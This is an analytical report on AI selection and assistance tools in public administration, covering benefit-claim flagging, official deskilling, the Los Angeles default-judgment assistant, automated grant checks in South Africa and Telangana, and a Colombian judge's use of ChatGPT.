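In 2026 the UK Department for Work and Pensions ran a live test of a model that chooses which claims to review for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. A model like this determines which claims an official sees, but doesn't recommend a decision on them.

Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 claims contain a mistake. A model flags 4,000 claims, and officials review them perfectly and find 1,000 mistakes. A random selection of 4,000 would have contained about 200, so the model is useful. The officials' judgement settled every flagged claim but had no effect on the other 96,000, which still contain 4,000 mistakes. Some of those will be underpayments to people who don't know they are owed money.

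The results can also mislead the department about who makes mistakes. Suppose the claimants belong to two groups of 50,000, with 2,500 mistakes in each. The model flags 3,200 people from the first group and 800 from the second, and officials find mistakes in a quarter of the flagged cases in each group, which is 800 in the first and 200 in the second. The first group then looks four times as error-prone, even though the officials did nothing wrong, and a new model trained on these results would probably flag it even more. To see the problem, the department would also have to review a random sample of unflagged claims.

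### When is being selected a significant effect?

Data protection law restricts solely automated decisions only if they have a legal or similarly significant effect. Flagging a case does not change anyone's legal position, so this restriction applies only if being flagged has a similarly significant effect in itself.

When the Dutch government faced this question over tax returns and benefit applications, the national data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advised the minister for taxation in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). The regulator interprets "decision" broadly, to cover any choice a system makes that has consequences for a person. It also notes that software which marks 1% of applications as risky has profiled the other 99% as low-risk. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies then depends mainly on whether the consequences are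 significant.

| What follows from being selected | Is it significant, in the regulator's view? |
|---|---|
| A request for more information | Normally not, despite the time and effort |
| A routine check that the person could expect | Normally not |
| A higher chance that a real mistake comes to light | Not by itself |
| A higher chance of serious consequences | It can be |
| Repeated intrusive investigations because of one old flag | Usually |
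| Automatic sharing of the flag with other authorities | Usually |

The third row is defensible, since nobody has a right to have a mistake go undetected. That is less reassuring for people who made no mistake, who were 3,000 of the 4,000 people flagged in the example above. The regulator relies on discrimination law to deal with flags that fall unfairly on one group, and expects authorities to investigate that risk beforehand and periodically afterwards.

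On this reasoning, a Universal Credit review would normally be insignificant if the claimant kept receiving her money and only had to send a bank statement. If the system stopped her payment until an official was free, she might miss the rent, and a review three weeks later would come too late. The ICO's draft guidance leads to the same result in Britain, because it requires a human to step in before the decision takes effect.

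Not being selected can also matter. In the Dutch tax system, a computer settles unselected returns without an official. The regulator accepts this because the amount of tax doesn't depend on the risk profile. But when Marsh reads five files an hour and clears the other 55 on their scores, the applicants at risk are those not selected. If software picks the five, a medical letter about damp in a child's bedroom may go unread, and the score becomes the decision, much as in SCHUFA. An authority therefore has to consider what happens by default to people who aren't selected.

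Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds three practical demands. The official who handles a flagged case must understand how the selection works, or she can't judge whether it was justified. The final decision must tell the person that the authority used risk selection. And a system that looks for mistakes that disadvantage the state should also look for mistakes that cost the citizen money. The last demand would change the purpose of many selection tools. The regulator hadn't investigated any particular system, so its advice doesn't show how far Dutch authorities fall short.

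### What registers leave out

Governments rarely publish enough to show where they use these tools. Open Rights Group notes that neither asylum tool appears in Britain's register of algorithms. The Home Office says it is completing its records retrospectively. According to Illingworth, the department's only entry concerns visitor visas, while the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have all registered summarising tools.

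Canada's federal register is much fuller, and most of the systems Das and colleagues found in it serve staff instead of dealing with the public. Internal use covers more than summaries and flags, but this finding suggests that a register limited to decision-making systems would miss most of what government does with AI. The Canadian entries obscure officials' discretion and training. A register would need to show both, along with how often officials open the original document behind a summary and what happens to the cases a selection tool leaves out.

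## Do officials lose skill when AI does part of their work?

Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability through lack of practice, or the failure to acquire it in the first place. An asylum official who works from AI summaries all year, for example, gets little practice at reading 50-page transcripts. If a summary leaves out a threat to the claimant's sister, the official can find it only by reading the transcript. Her unaided accuracy, meaning how often she decides correctly without the AI, is a measure of whether she can still do this.

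Discussions of deskilling tend to run together four processes, and an office can suffer from one without the others.

Officials can lose skills they no longer practise. An adjudicator who wrote her own decisions for ten years and has edited the software's drafts for the last three may struggle to write a decision without a draft.

New officials who have only edited AI drafts may never learn to write their own. Their managers also have no earlier work, done without AI, to compare with what they produce now.

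Knowledge of the rules can move from the staff to the software and its supplier. Suppose the office has always accepted short staffing as a reason to quit if the claimant complained to her manager first. Once somebody writes that rule into the software's instructions, officials no longer need to know it, and after a few years perhaps only the supplier will know it.

Officials can also keep the skill but lose the confidence or standing to use it. For example, the official in the southern appeal office might see that a draft ignores page 31 and send it anyway.

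Strictly, only fading skill and failure to learn are deskilling. An auditor can detect both by testing people without the AI. To detect lost confidence, the auditor has to ask for a judgement before showing the score and again afterwards. If Marsh is right before she sees the score and wrong afterwards, training her in the housing rules won't help.

Evidence on knowledge moving into software comes from a private company. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, describes them learning new skills with AI while writing down what they knew from experience to guide the AI's work. Writing this knowledge down isn't obviously a loss, because a written standard remains after staff retire, while the private question banks that Colorado's adjudicators kept in Excel may disappear when their owners leave. It becomes a problem if the supplier keeps the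 written version and the agency has to ask a contractor how it applies its own rules.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described much of this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who think human operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves operators to do the tasks the designers don't know how to automate and watch the machine for failures.

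When an automated system fails, conditions are unusual, so the operator needs more skill than average. But the operator has spent months watching the system instead of controlling it. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently if they rarely need it. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, because this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. The operators of Bainbridge's day had run their plants by hand before automation and were still "riding on their skills", but she saw no reason to expect the same skills in their successors. Her last irony is that the automated systems that work best may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

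The same could happen in an unemployment office. Suppose an adjudicator decides 50 claims a week, 40 simple and ten difficult, and software takes over the simple ones. She no longer sees the claims that taught her what an ordinary resignation looks like, and that knowledge is how she noticed that Dana's was unusual. A recruit who starts with only the difficult claims has to learn the rule and its exceptions at the same time.

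The comparison with a control room has limits. An operator may have only minutes to act, while an adjudicator can look up the guidance or ask a colleague, so forgetting the rules matters less for the adjudicator. Adjudicators in a benefits office also get much worse feedback. A plant operator soon sees the effect of a wrong setting, but an adjudicator may learn of a wrong refusal months later, and only if the claimant appeals. Officials therefore probably learned less from practice than operators did, and so have less skill to lose.

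Bainbridge's remarks on monitoring apply better to officials. She cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can watch a source for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An official can likewise type "agree, evidence considered" 200 times without considering the evidence.

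She also thought that skill gave workers status and the confidence that they could take over if they had to. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

### Who remembers the old way?

Staff turnover can erode an office's experience of deciding cases without AI, even if no official forgets anything. Suppose 100 officials have been deciding cases without AI when a tool is introduced. Each year after that, a fifth of the staff leave at random, and every recruit starts with the tool. After one year, 80 of the original officials remain. About 33 remain after five years (100 × 0.8⁵), and about 11 after ten.

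After five years, two thirds of the office's officials have never decided a case there without the tool. If a manager picks three officials at random to check a doubtful batch of decisions, there is a 30% chance that all three come from this group (0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67).

The result depends heavily on who leaves. If only a tenth of the remaining original staff leave each year, 59 of every 100 are still there after five years. Recruits often leave sooner than long-serving staff, which would slow the loss, while a wave of retirements would speed it up. Some recruits will also have learned the work elsewhere.

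The usual statistics would miss this loss of skill, because the office would go on issuing decisions at the same rate. An opinion piece in Social Europe mainly complains that institutions measure output, which AI sustains, and that almost none record what their staff can do without the system. LSE's *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*, a reflection by public policy students who discussed future skills with a small group of Bank of England staff, also reports that few public bodies appear to monitor whether skills are decaying. Neither piece counts how many do. An agency that wants to know whether its staff are losing skill should test them before it introduces the tool, because a few years later few people who have worked without it will be left to compare with recruits.

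### Officials: the missing measurement

A limited search for 2025 and 2026 studies of caseworkers, adjudicators and judges found none that tracked how accurately they decide without AI over time, and none on whether AI narrows the differences between adjudicators. Claims that AI is or isn't deskilling officials are therefore predictions.

*Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) warns that caseworkers who gradually hand over critical tasks may lose skill and knowledge through lack of practice, but it bases this on research into other kinds of work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies a setting closer to a public office, testing an assistant for cases that a court may decide against a defendant who never responded. People using it became more accurate because they followed its correct recommendations. The test was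 short, and the paper acknowledges that weeks or months of use could lead people to rely on the assistant too much or too little.

The child protection trial by Grimon and Mills ran for 17 months in the kind of office where loss of skill would be most worrying, with inexperienced workers and high turnover. Teams made better decisions with the risk score than without it. But the same teams handled both kinds of case, so if using the score had gradually weakened their unaided judgement, they would have done worse on the cases without it, and the score would have looked more helpful than it was. One way to check would be to compare the earliest and latest cases without a score. Grimon and Mills call for longer studies, and think the long-run effect could equally be good, since other research suggests that people working with AI can learn to make better decisions.

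### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. After that, whether doctors used the tool in an examination depended on the date. The study compares examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average. Their detection rate fell from 28.4%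 of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

This was an observational study, and other things changed during it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload may have left doctors rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may only have changed their habits.

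*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The first point is weak because adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth. That is much the same proportion as the main result, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Detection of advanced growths did hold steady, which is more reassuring, though the doctors found few of them in either period.

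Even with the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, which is also below the 28.4% that the same centres had achieved before they had the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that AI had lowered the doctors' unaided performance, and that trials comparing examinations with and without AI therefore overstate its benefit. But a change in patients or workload could have lowered both rates. The researchers still found the fall after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, because nobody had recorded it.

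In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, skill reallocation. If a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may give less attention to spotting them and more to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. They think this is unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that better trials must establish whether the effect is real.

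### The Norwegian trial

The closest study to a replication found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

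| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the tool. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors ended at about the level where they began, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly learned anything from the AI. This result is uncertain because some of them did very few examinations in the last phase (one did 14).

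The trial's results don't rule out a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors, but a fall as steep as the one in Poland looks unlikely. The tool had not helped these doctors, though, so they may never have relied on it.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and worked without it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. A loss of skill that appears while people are used to a tool and disappears after they stop using it would explain both results. This is only partly reassuring for a public office, because officials whose software suddenly fails would be in the same position as the Polish doctors, having used it until recently.

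Other medical evidence is inconclusive. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports on 53 endoscopists over three years. In examinations without AI, those who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. Doctors can improve for other reasons in three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one.

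The evidence for lost confidence is mostly anecdotal. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), about staff who plan radiation treatment, describes some clinicians deferring to AI when their own experience suggested otherwise. It also reports fading manual skill, based on an informal exercise in which a couple of staff drew up a plan without AI. In the Spanish collection of expert comments, the AI professor Allan Tucker suggests that medical experts may feel the same pressure to agree as the official in the southern appeal office.

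### Programmers who learned less

Evidence on newcomers is stronger, because researchers can assign beginners to learn with or without AI. But it comes from programming and schoolwork.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using a library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about four points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

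The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. If the same holds for officials, those who work with AI may be less able to catch its mistakes.

Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants had it do all the coding and averaged 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65%, while taking about two and a half minutes longer. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

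Later experiments mostly agree. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computing students built a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code directly and others with a chatbot that offered only short generic examples. Students with the agent built a better game but understood it much less well. Novices with the agent handed in code as accurate as the experts' but did worse on questions about it, so a manager who looked only at the finished work would have rated them equal. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their program straight afterwards, against 48% of those who used ChatGPT. That is a modest finding, since people can hardly remember a line they never wrote, but the ChatGPT group also did worse on the whole quiz, both straight afterwards and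 later.

The pattern also appears outside programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who practised fractions with AI did worse once it was taken away, and a second experiment with 667 people confirmed the result.

None of these experiments followed anyone through months of real work. A recruit who learns the unemployment rules more slowly with AI might still learn them eventually, but she seems more likely to stop learning once she knows enough to finish each day's files.

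### What a tool can teach

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews trials in which people used AI and were then tested without it, and finds effects ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive. In one trial of about 1,000 school pupils, an ordinary GPT-4 tutor improved their practice work but lowered later unaided exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused no detectable harm. In another trial, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation, a very large effect.

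Fan suggests that the outcome depends on who does the thinking, but the trials haven't established this because they varied the tool, not who did the thinking. If Fan is right, a trainee would learn more from software that criticises her draft than from software that writes it. A tool can also help novices without teaching them. The two weaker Colorado adjudicators caught up only while they had the tool, so it doesn't seem to have made them better at the job.

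AI might also make officials more consistent. If every adjudicator starts from the same draft, two claimants with the same story are more likely to get the same answer, and a weak adjudicator may do less damage. That would help claimants, but it wouldn't show that the adjudicators are skilled. Balepur's novices matched the experts as long as the agent wrote the code. Sharing a draft also spreads any mistake in it, and officials who know the rules less well will find the mistake harder to spot.

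An adjudicator who no longer types up summaries could use the time to ring Dana and ask about the night shift, and would get better at interviewing with practice. Whether she can do this depends on how the office uses the time saved.

It doesn't matter if officials lose some skills, such as working out a housing award by hand. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that people who give up technical skills may develop others, such as judgement and self-reflection. It also acknowledges that there is no sure way to stop people from always handing over the same narrow skill first. Officials still need to be able to read long files, but this is the skill they are most likely to hand over first, since summarising is among the easiest tasks to give to a language model.

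### Skills that officials still need

The answer depends on what the agency expects its officials to do. An official who checks the software for errors must be able to recognise a wrong answer, but doesn't need to produce a right one at full speed. An official who hears appeals has to form her own view of disputed facts. During an outage, officials have to do the whole job themselves, unless the agency decides that its cases can wait.

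| Skill | To detect errors | To hear appeals | To work through an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a long file and noticing what matters | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Knowing the rules and their usual exceptions | Needed | Needed | Needed, with the guidance to hand |
| Questioning a claimant | Needed when the file is incomplete | Needed | Needed |
| Writing reasons from nothing | Rarely needed | Needed if the draft is wrong | Needed |
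| Calculating an award by hand | A rough sense of the right amount will do | Needed only if the amount is in dispute | Needed, unless there is a spare calculator |
| Remembering paragraph numbers | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

Knowledge helps officials resist wrong suggestions, but less than one would hope. In the Los Angeles experiment, many caseworkers evidently knew the answer to an easy question but accepted the chatbot's wrong suggestion instead. An agency's officials could therefore keep all their knowledge and still miss most of the AI's errors.

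The people who hear appeals usually learned the work by deciding ordinary claims. If software decides those claims, the appeal office will eventually recruit people who have never decided one. Such a referee could still check that a draft follows from the facts it states, but she would need to know what a transcript like Dana's normally contains to notice that the draft leaves out page 31.

The office can wait out an outage that lasts a morning, but in one that lasts a month, staff would have to decide claims without the tool because claimants have rent to pay. Five years after the tool arrived, about 33 of the office's 100 staff would have worked without it before, and they would have to teach the other 67 while deciding claims themselves.

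## What changes in offices with few staff and large backlogs?

Many public bodies could not spare anyone for that teaching, because they fall behind even on an ordinary day. A low-resource institution has far less staff, money or technical expertise than its caseload requires. Such institutions have the most to gain from time-saving software, but the fewest people to notice its errors. Rich countries have such institutions too, including the largest trial court in the United States.

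### Four minutes a file

When a company in Los Angeles sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't reply, the company can ask the court for a default judgment. It then wins without a trial and may be able to take part of the person's wages. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond. If the debt is too old, or the company can't prove it owns the debt, court staff are usually the only people who might notice.

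*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports that court staff review up to 30,000 default judgment requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, an estimate based on the weekly number of requests and the attorney-hours set aside for them. At that rate, the work takes 2,000 hours a year. Law students whom the researchers had trained to check the files took 14.1 minutes per file, which would come to 7,050 hours. If a full-time reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, the court has the equivalent of about 1.25 reviewers but would need about 4.4 at the students' pace.

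An experienced attorney knows where to look and may not need 14 minutes. But four minutes allows about four seconds a page for the average 55-page file, and the attorney has to verify more than a dozen requirements in that time.

The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys other firms' unpaid debts. In 4% of them, a defect such as a debt past the four-year time limit or missing proof of ownership should have prevented judgment. In 10%, the court should have awarded less money. In 32%, the company should first have had to correct its papers. If these cases are typical, the court wrongly gives judgment against about 1,200 people a year, although the sample is so small that the true number could be 600 or 2,400.

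In one group of 92 cases from a random sample of requests, six had defects that should have barred judgment. The court granted all 92 requests, which means staff missed all six defects with no AI to defer to. Software that recommended granting every request would have produced the same outcomes, so human review in this court was already close to nominal before AI.

### An assistant that shows the page

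The researchers built their assistant with the court's judges and attorneys. For each requirement, the software retrieves the pages most likely to matter, and a language model (GPT-4.1, long since surpassed by newer models) picks out the relevant quotations and tables. The software then looks for each one in the original file and discards any it can't find. After this check, the model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the highlighted passages. The check should prevent the official from seeing invented quotations, but the model can still overlook a relevant passage or misread one it found.

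To test the assistant, the researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without it. Each student received 80 minutes of training and 12 files, with at most ten minutes per file.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
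| Chain of ownership | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |

Average accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, a gain of 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0% in relative terms. Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster. They also did slightly better than the assistant alone on most requirements, though chance could explain the difference. Accuracy improved most where students had to find a fact in a long document.

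The trial gives much less evidence about the most serious defects, those that should have ended the case, because students in each group encountered them only 11 times. Students without the assistant rejected eight of the 11 cases, and those with it rejected nine. The assistant made a clearer difference when the company had asked for too much money. Students caught 11 of 18 such cases without it and 17 of 18 with it.

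Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, doing far better than the Los Angeles caseworkers did with a chatbot's wrong suggestions. But they accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that students without the assistant had judged correctly. Citations make recommendations quicker to check, but some people still accept them without checking.

The assistant would save the court less time than the students' results suggest. The researchers' figures imply that students took about 5.8 minutes a file without the assistant and 4.3 minutes with it, but the court already spends only four. The assistant could therefore let the court check its files much better in roughly the hours it spends now. A court administrator who hears "26% faster" may instead expect the time per file to fall from four minutes to three, which would free about 500 hours a year but leave attorneys even less time to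 open the citations.

The results with students also do not show what court staff would do. The students had more time than the staff, an explicit checklist and a single session, while staff may have handled hundreds of these cases. Even without the assistant, the students were much more willing than staff to reject a request. The assistant might help the court more than it helped the students, by pointing to defects that staff now miss, or attorneys who almost always grant judgment might click past its warnings. A year-long study planned in the court should help settle this.

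### The cost of doing without

Refusing to use AI does not guarantee people a careful human decision. In Missouri, applicants for food assistance have to complete an interview, usually by ringing a call centre. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) discusses *Holmes v. Knodell*, in which a judge found the centre so congested that it violated applicants' right to due process. Up to half of all refusals were procedural, for reasons such as a missed interview. These applicants lost the benefit because they couldn't get through, not because an algorithm had judged them ineligible. The agency had 200 to 300 staff for several kinds of work, and had estimated that it needed more than 400 to answer calls promptly.

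A backlog like this creates more work. About 32% of callers who reached the interview queue hung up before anyone answered. Customers of a private firm might go elsewhere, but people who need food assistance call again. If 32% of all calls fail and everyone keeps trying, 100 interviews take about 147 calls. Daw and colleagues argue that the usual staffing formula leaves out these repeat calls, so its staffing estimates are too low.

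Their model also suggests that an agency can manage with fewer new staff if it shortens each call or requires people to renew their benefits less often. AI could help shorten calls by preparing the official for the interview. Less frequent renewals don't require AI, so a short-staffed agency should probably consider them before buying AI.

It is even harder for an office to refuse AI when the people filing cases use it. The Los Angeles researchers think debt buyers may use AI to file cases faster, and the court's collection cases have been increasing since 2022. If filings doubled and staffing stayed the same, the four minutes available for each case would fall to two.

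So the fair comparison is between AI and the office as it really works. Even an imperfect assistant could be a large improvement for the 1,200 people who may wrongly lose their cases in Los Angeles each year. But the assistant depends on the case file containing the evidence. South Africa automated a much larger set of decisions using records that were often wrong.

### Eight million grants

In May 2020 South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for working-age adults without the means to support themselves. About 8 million people now receive R370 (US$23) a month (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). From April 2022, people could apply only online. The South African Social Security Agency checked each applicant against government records on tax, student aid and unemployment insurance. It also asked banks how much money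 had reached the applicant's account that month. Anyone who had received more than the limit, which has been R624 since August 2022, didn't qualify.

Two campaign groups challenged these rules, and in January 2025 the High Court of South Africa largely agreed with them in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). Government databases still contained out-of-date entries. The bank check, which the agency's own reports described as a blunt instrument, treated every deposit as income, including money the applicant was holding for somebody else. A woman whose cousin paid R700 into her account for a family funeral would have seemed too well off for help.

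Someone refused in this way could appeal to a human tribunal, but only online and without new evidence, so the tribunal had to work from the original application and could not hear about the funeral. According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, the campaign groups told the appeal court that the databases wrongly excluded people at a rate of 33% and that 99% of appeals failed. Those are one side's figures, but a very high failure rate is likely when reviewers can't receive new facts, whether or not the first decisions were right.

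South Africa's Treasury defended the checks as protection against fraud and waste in a huge scheme. Judge Leonard Twala accepted that the scale created a serious risk of abuse, but found that the government was using the barriers to save money. By the judge's figures, more than 18.3 million people were eligible, but the government had budgeted for 10.5 million. He declared the online-only rule, the database checks and the bank check unconstitutional. He also struck out the ban on new evidence in appeals, which the government had already conceded was too narrow.

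The number of people receiving the grant fell sharply when the 2022 rules came in. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the digital application process. Mark Gaffley, who wrote it, works for an organisation that has joined the appeal as a friend of the court, according to Gaertner's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants*. The judgment reports that between March and April 2022, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The agency thus approved about 69% of applications both before and after the change. Most of the missing people had not applied, so automated checks had not refused them. The online form may have kept many of them away, but the government had also just cut the income limit from R595 to R350.

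An auditor who studied only the refusals would miss all of these people. An official who carefully reviewed every file would also miss them, because they had no file.

Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that without human review the checks can't capture the context of informal livelihoods. They work for the law centre that represents Gaffley's organisation, but their point is sound. A street trader's deposits may be mostly money she owes her suppliers, and she could explain this to an official in a minute.

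When a court strikes down an automated check, the office still has to find officials to do the work by hand. In March 2023, 14 million people applied for the South African grant. Checking each application by hand for ten minutes would take 2.3 million hours, or about 1,460 officials working for a year. An office that has automated recently can bring back its old procedure if enough staff remember it. The South African agency used database and bank checks from the grant's first months, so its staff have probably never assessed these claims by hand on anything like this scale.

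The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026, and Damons reported on 25 November that the court had not yet ruled. *South Africa* (2026), Damons's report from the hearing, describes a judge questioning whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. Better software would not end that dispute, because even a perfectly accurate system would have approved millions more people than the government had budgeted for.

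### Could officials in Telangana overrule the match?

The Indian state of Telangana kept officials involved in the process. Its software, Samagra Vedika, combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. Names and addresses vary between databases, so the software estimates which records belong to the same person. Food security cards entitle families to subsidised grain, and from 2016 the state used the software to find cardholders who broke one of the eligibility rules, for instance by owning a car.

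The Pulitzer Center's journalistic investigation *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) found that officials had to consult the software before deciding, and could depart from it only if they gave reasons and evidence. They often sided with the software even after a family had proved it wrong. The southern appeal office has much the same rule, which makes agreeing with the software the easy choice.

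Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, lost her subsidised rice because software had confused her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. With a charity's help, she found the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials admitted the mistake but still refused her because of her family's income, which journalists report was within the limit. No official visited her home, where 13 people shared three rooms.

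A half-hour visit might have settled the matter, and officials used to make such visits routinely. But The Hans India's *Ration card applicants cry foul over rejection* reports that the state rejected 106,818 applications in one month, many without a field inspection. Half-hour visits for all of them would have taken more than 53,000 hours.

The state said it linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person less than 5% of the time. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court told the state to check all of the cancelled cards, about 1.9 million, in the field. The News Minute's *Should be cautious* reports that the judges also wanted officials to deal quickly with individual complaints. By July, 491,899 families had applied for a recheck. The state had processed 205,734 of these applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed.

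The journalists treat 7.5% as a minimum error rate, but the rate across all cancellations could be higher or lower. Families who knew they were eligible had more reason to apply, while others may have moved away or given up. Some may have become eligible since. The state also began cancelling cards in 2014, two years before it adopted the software, so Samagra Vedika can't have caused every mistake. Even so, thousands of families had probably gone without food they were entitled to.

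Telangana's information technology department replied that the old inspections had depended on officials' discretion, which was open to misuse and led to corruption. This deserves weight, because an official who can restore a card can also take a bribe to do it. *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme*, a report by India's state auditor, the CAG, criticised the opposite arrangement in the same state's pension scheme. It found that officers could not check applicants against other databases, including vehicle records, and that the list of beneficiaries was unreliable as a result. A database match is useful evidence when an official has time to test it, but in Bee's case it was treated as proof.

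The state kept using the software for new cards in 2024, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). An April 2026 document from MCRHRDI, the state's training institute for officials, shows three tiers of officials approving or rejecting each application. These three checks would do little to protect an applicant if every official relied on the same match.

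### Who understands the system?

Officials in Telangana also had trouble explaining the software's findings. The activist S.Q. Masood told the journalists that people could once get answers from local officials, who now "just don't know". The state refused the journalists' request for the source code and data formats because the supplier, Posidex Technologies, had rights over them.

Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) argues that buying such systems from private companies makes them harder for outsiders to investigate and helps everyone involved escape accountability. Rich agencies have this problem too, but they can hire engineers to test what they buy. An agency without engineers has to rely largely on the seller's account of the product's accuracy.

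Posidex advertises that its system can save a state several billion rupees a year by finding payments to ineligible people. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty, points out that once a state has paid for a system, it must catch enough ineligible people to justify the expense. If the state loosens the matching to catch more of them, it will also flag more people like Bee.

An institution can become locked into software even if no company supplies it. Some judges in Los Angeles are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay evidence. If the court adopts the assistant, someone will have to rewrite and retest part of the software whenever the judges change what staff must check, and a court with one and a quarter reviewers is unlikely to have a programmer as well. The researchers kept each requirement as separate as they could, but they describe this kind of lock-in as an open problem.

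### A Colombian judge and ChatGPT

Judges in a court that can't afford its own AI assistant may still use a public chatbot. In January 2023 a Colombian judge ruled on whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic boy's care, and quoted answers from ChatGPT in the judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court later examined whether the judge had left the decision to ChatGPT.

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the Corte Constitucional held that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge. The judge's ruling set out the judge's position, the relevant law and a precedent, then concluded that the fees obstructed the boy's treatment before it introduced the questions to ChatGPT. The judge had also kept the family's personal data out of those questions, but had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility.

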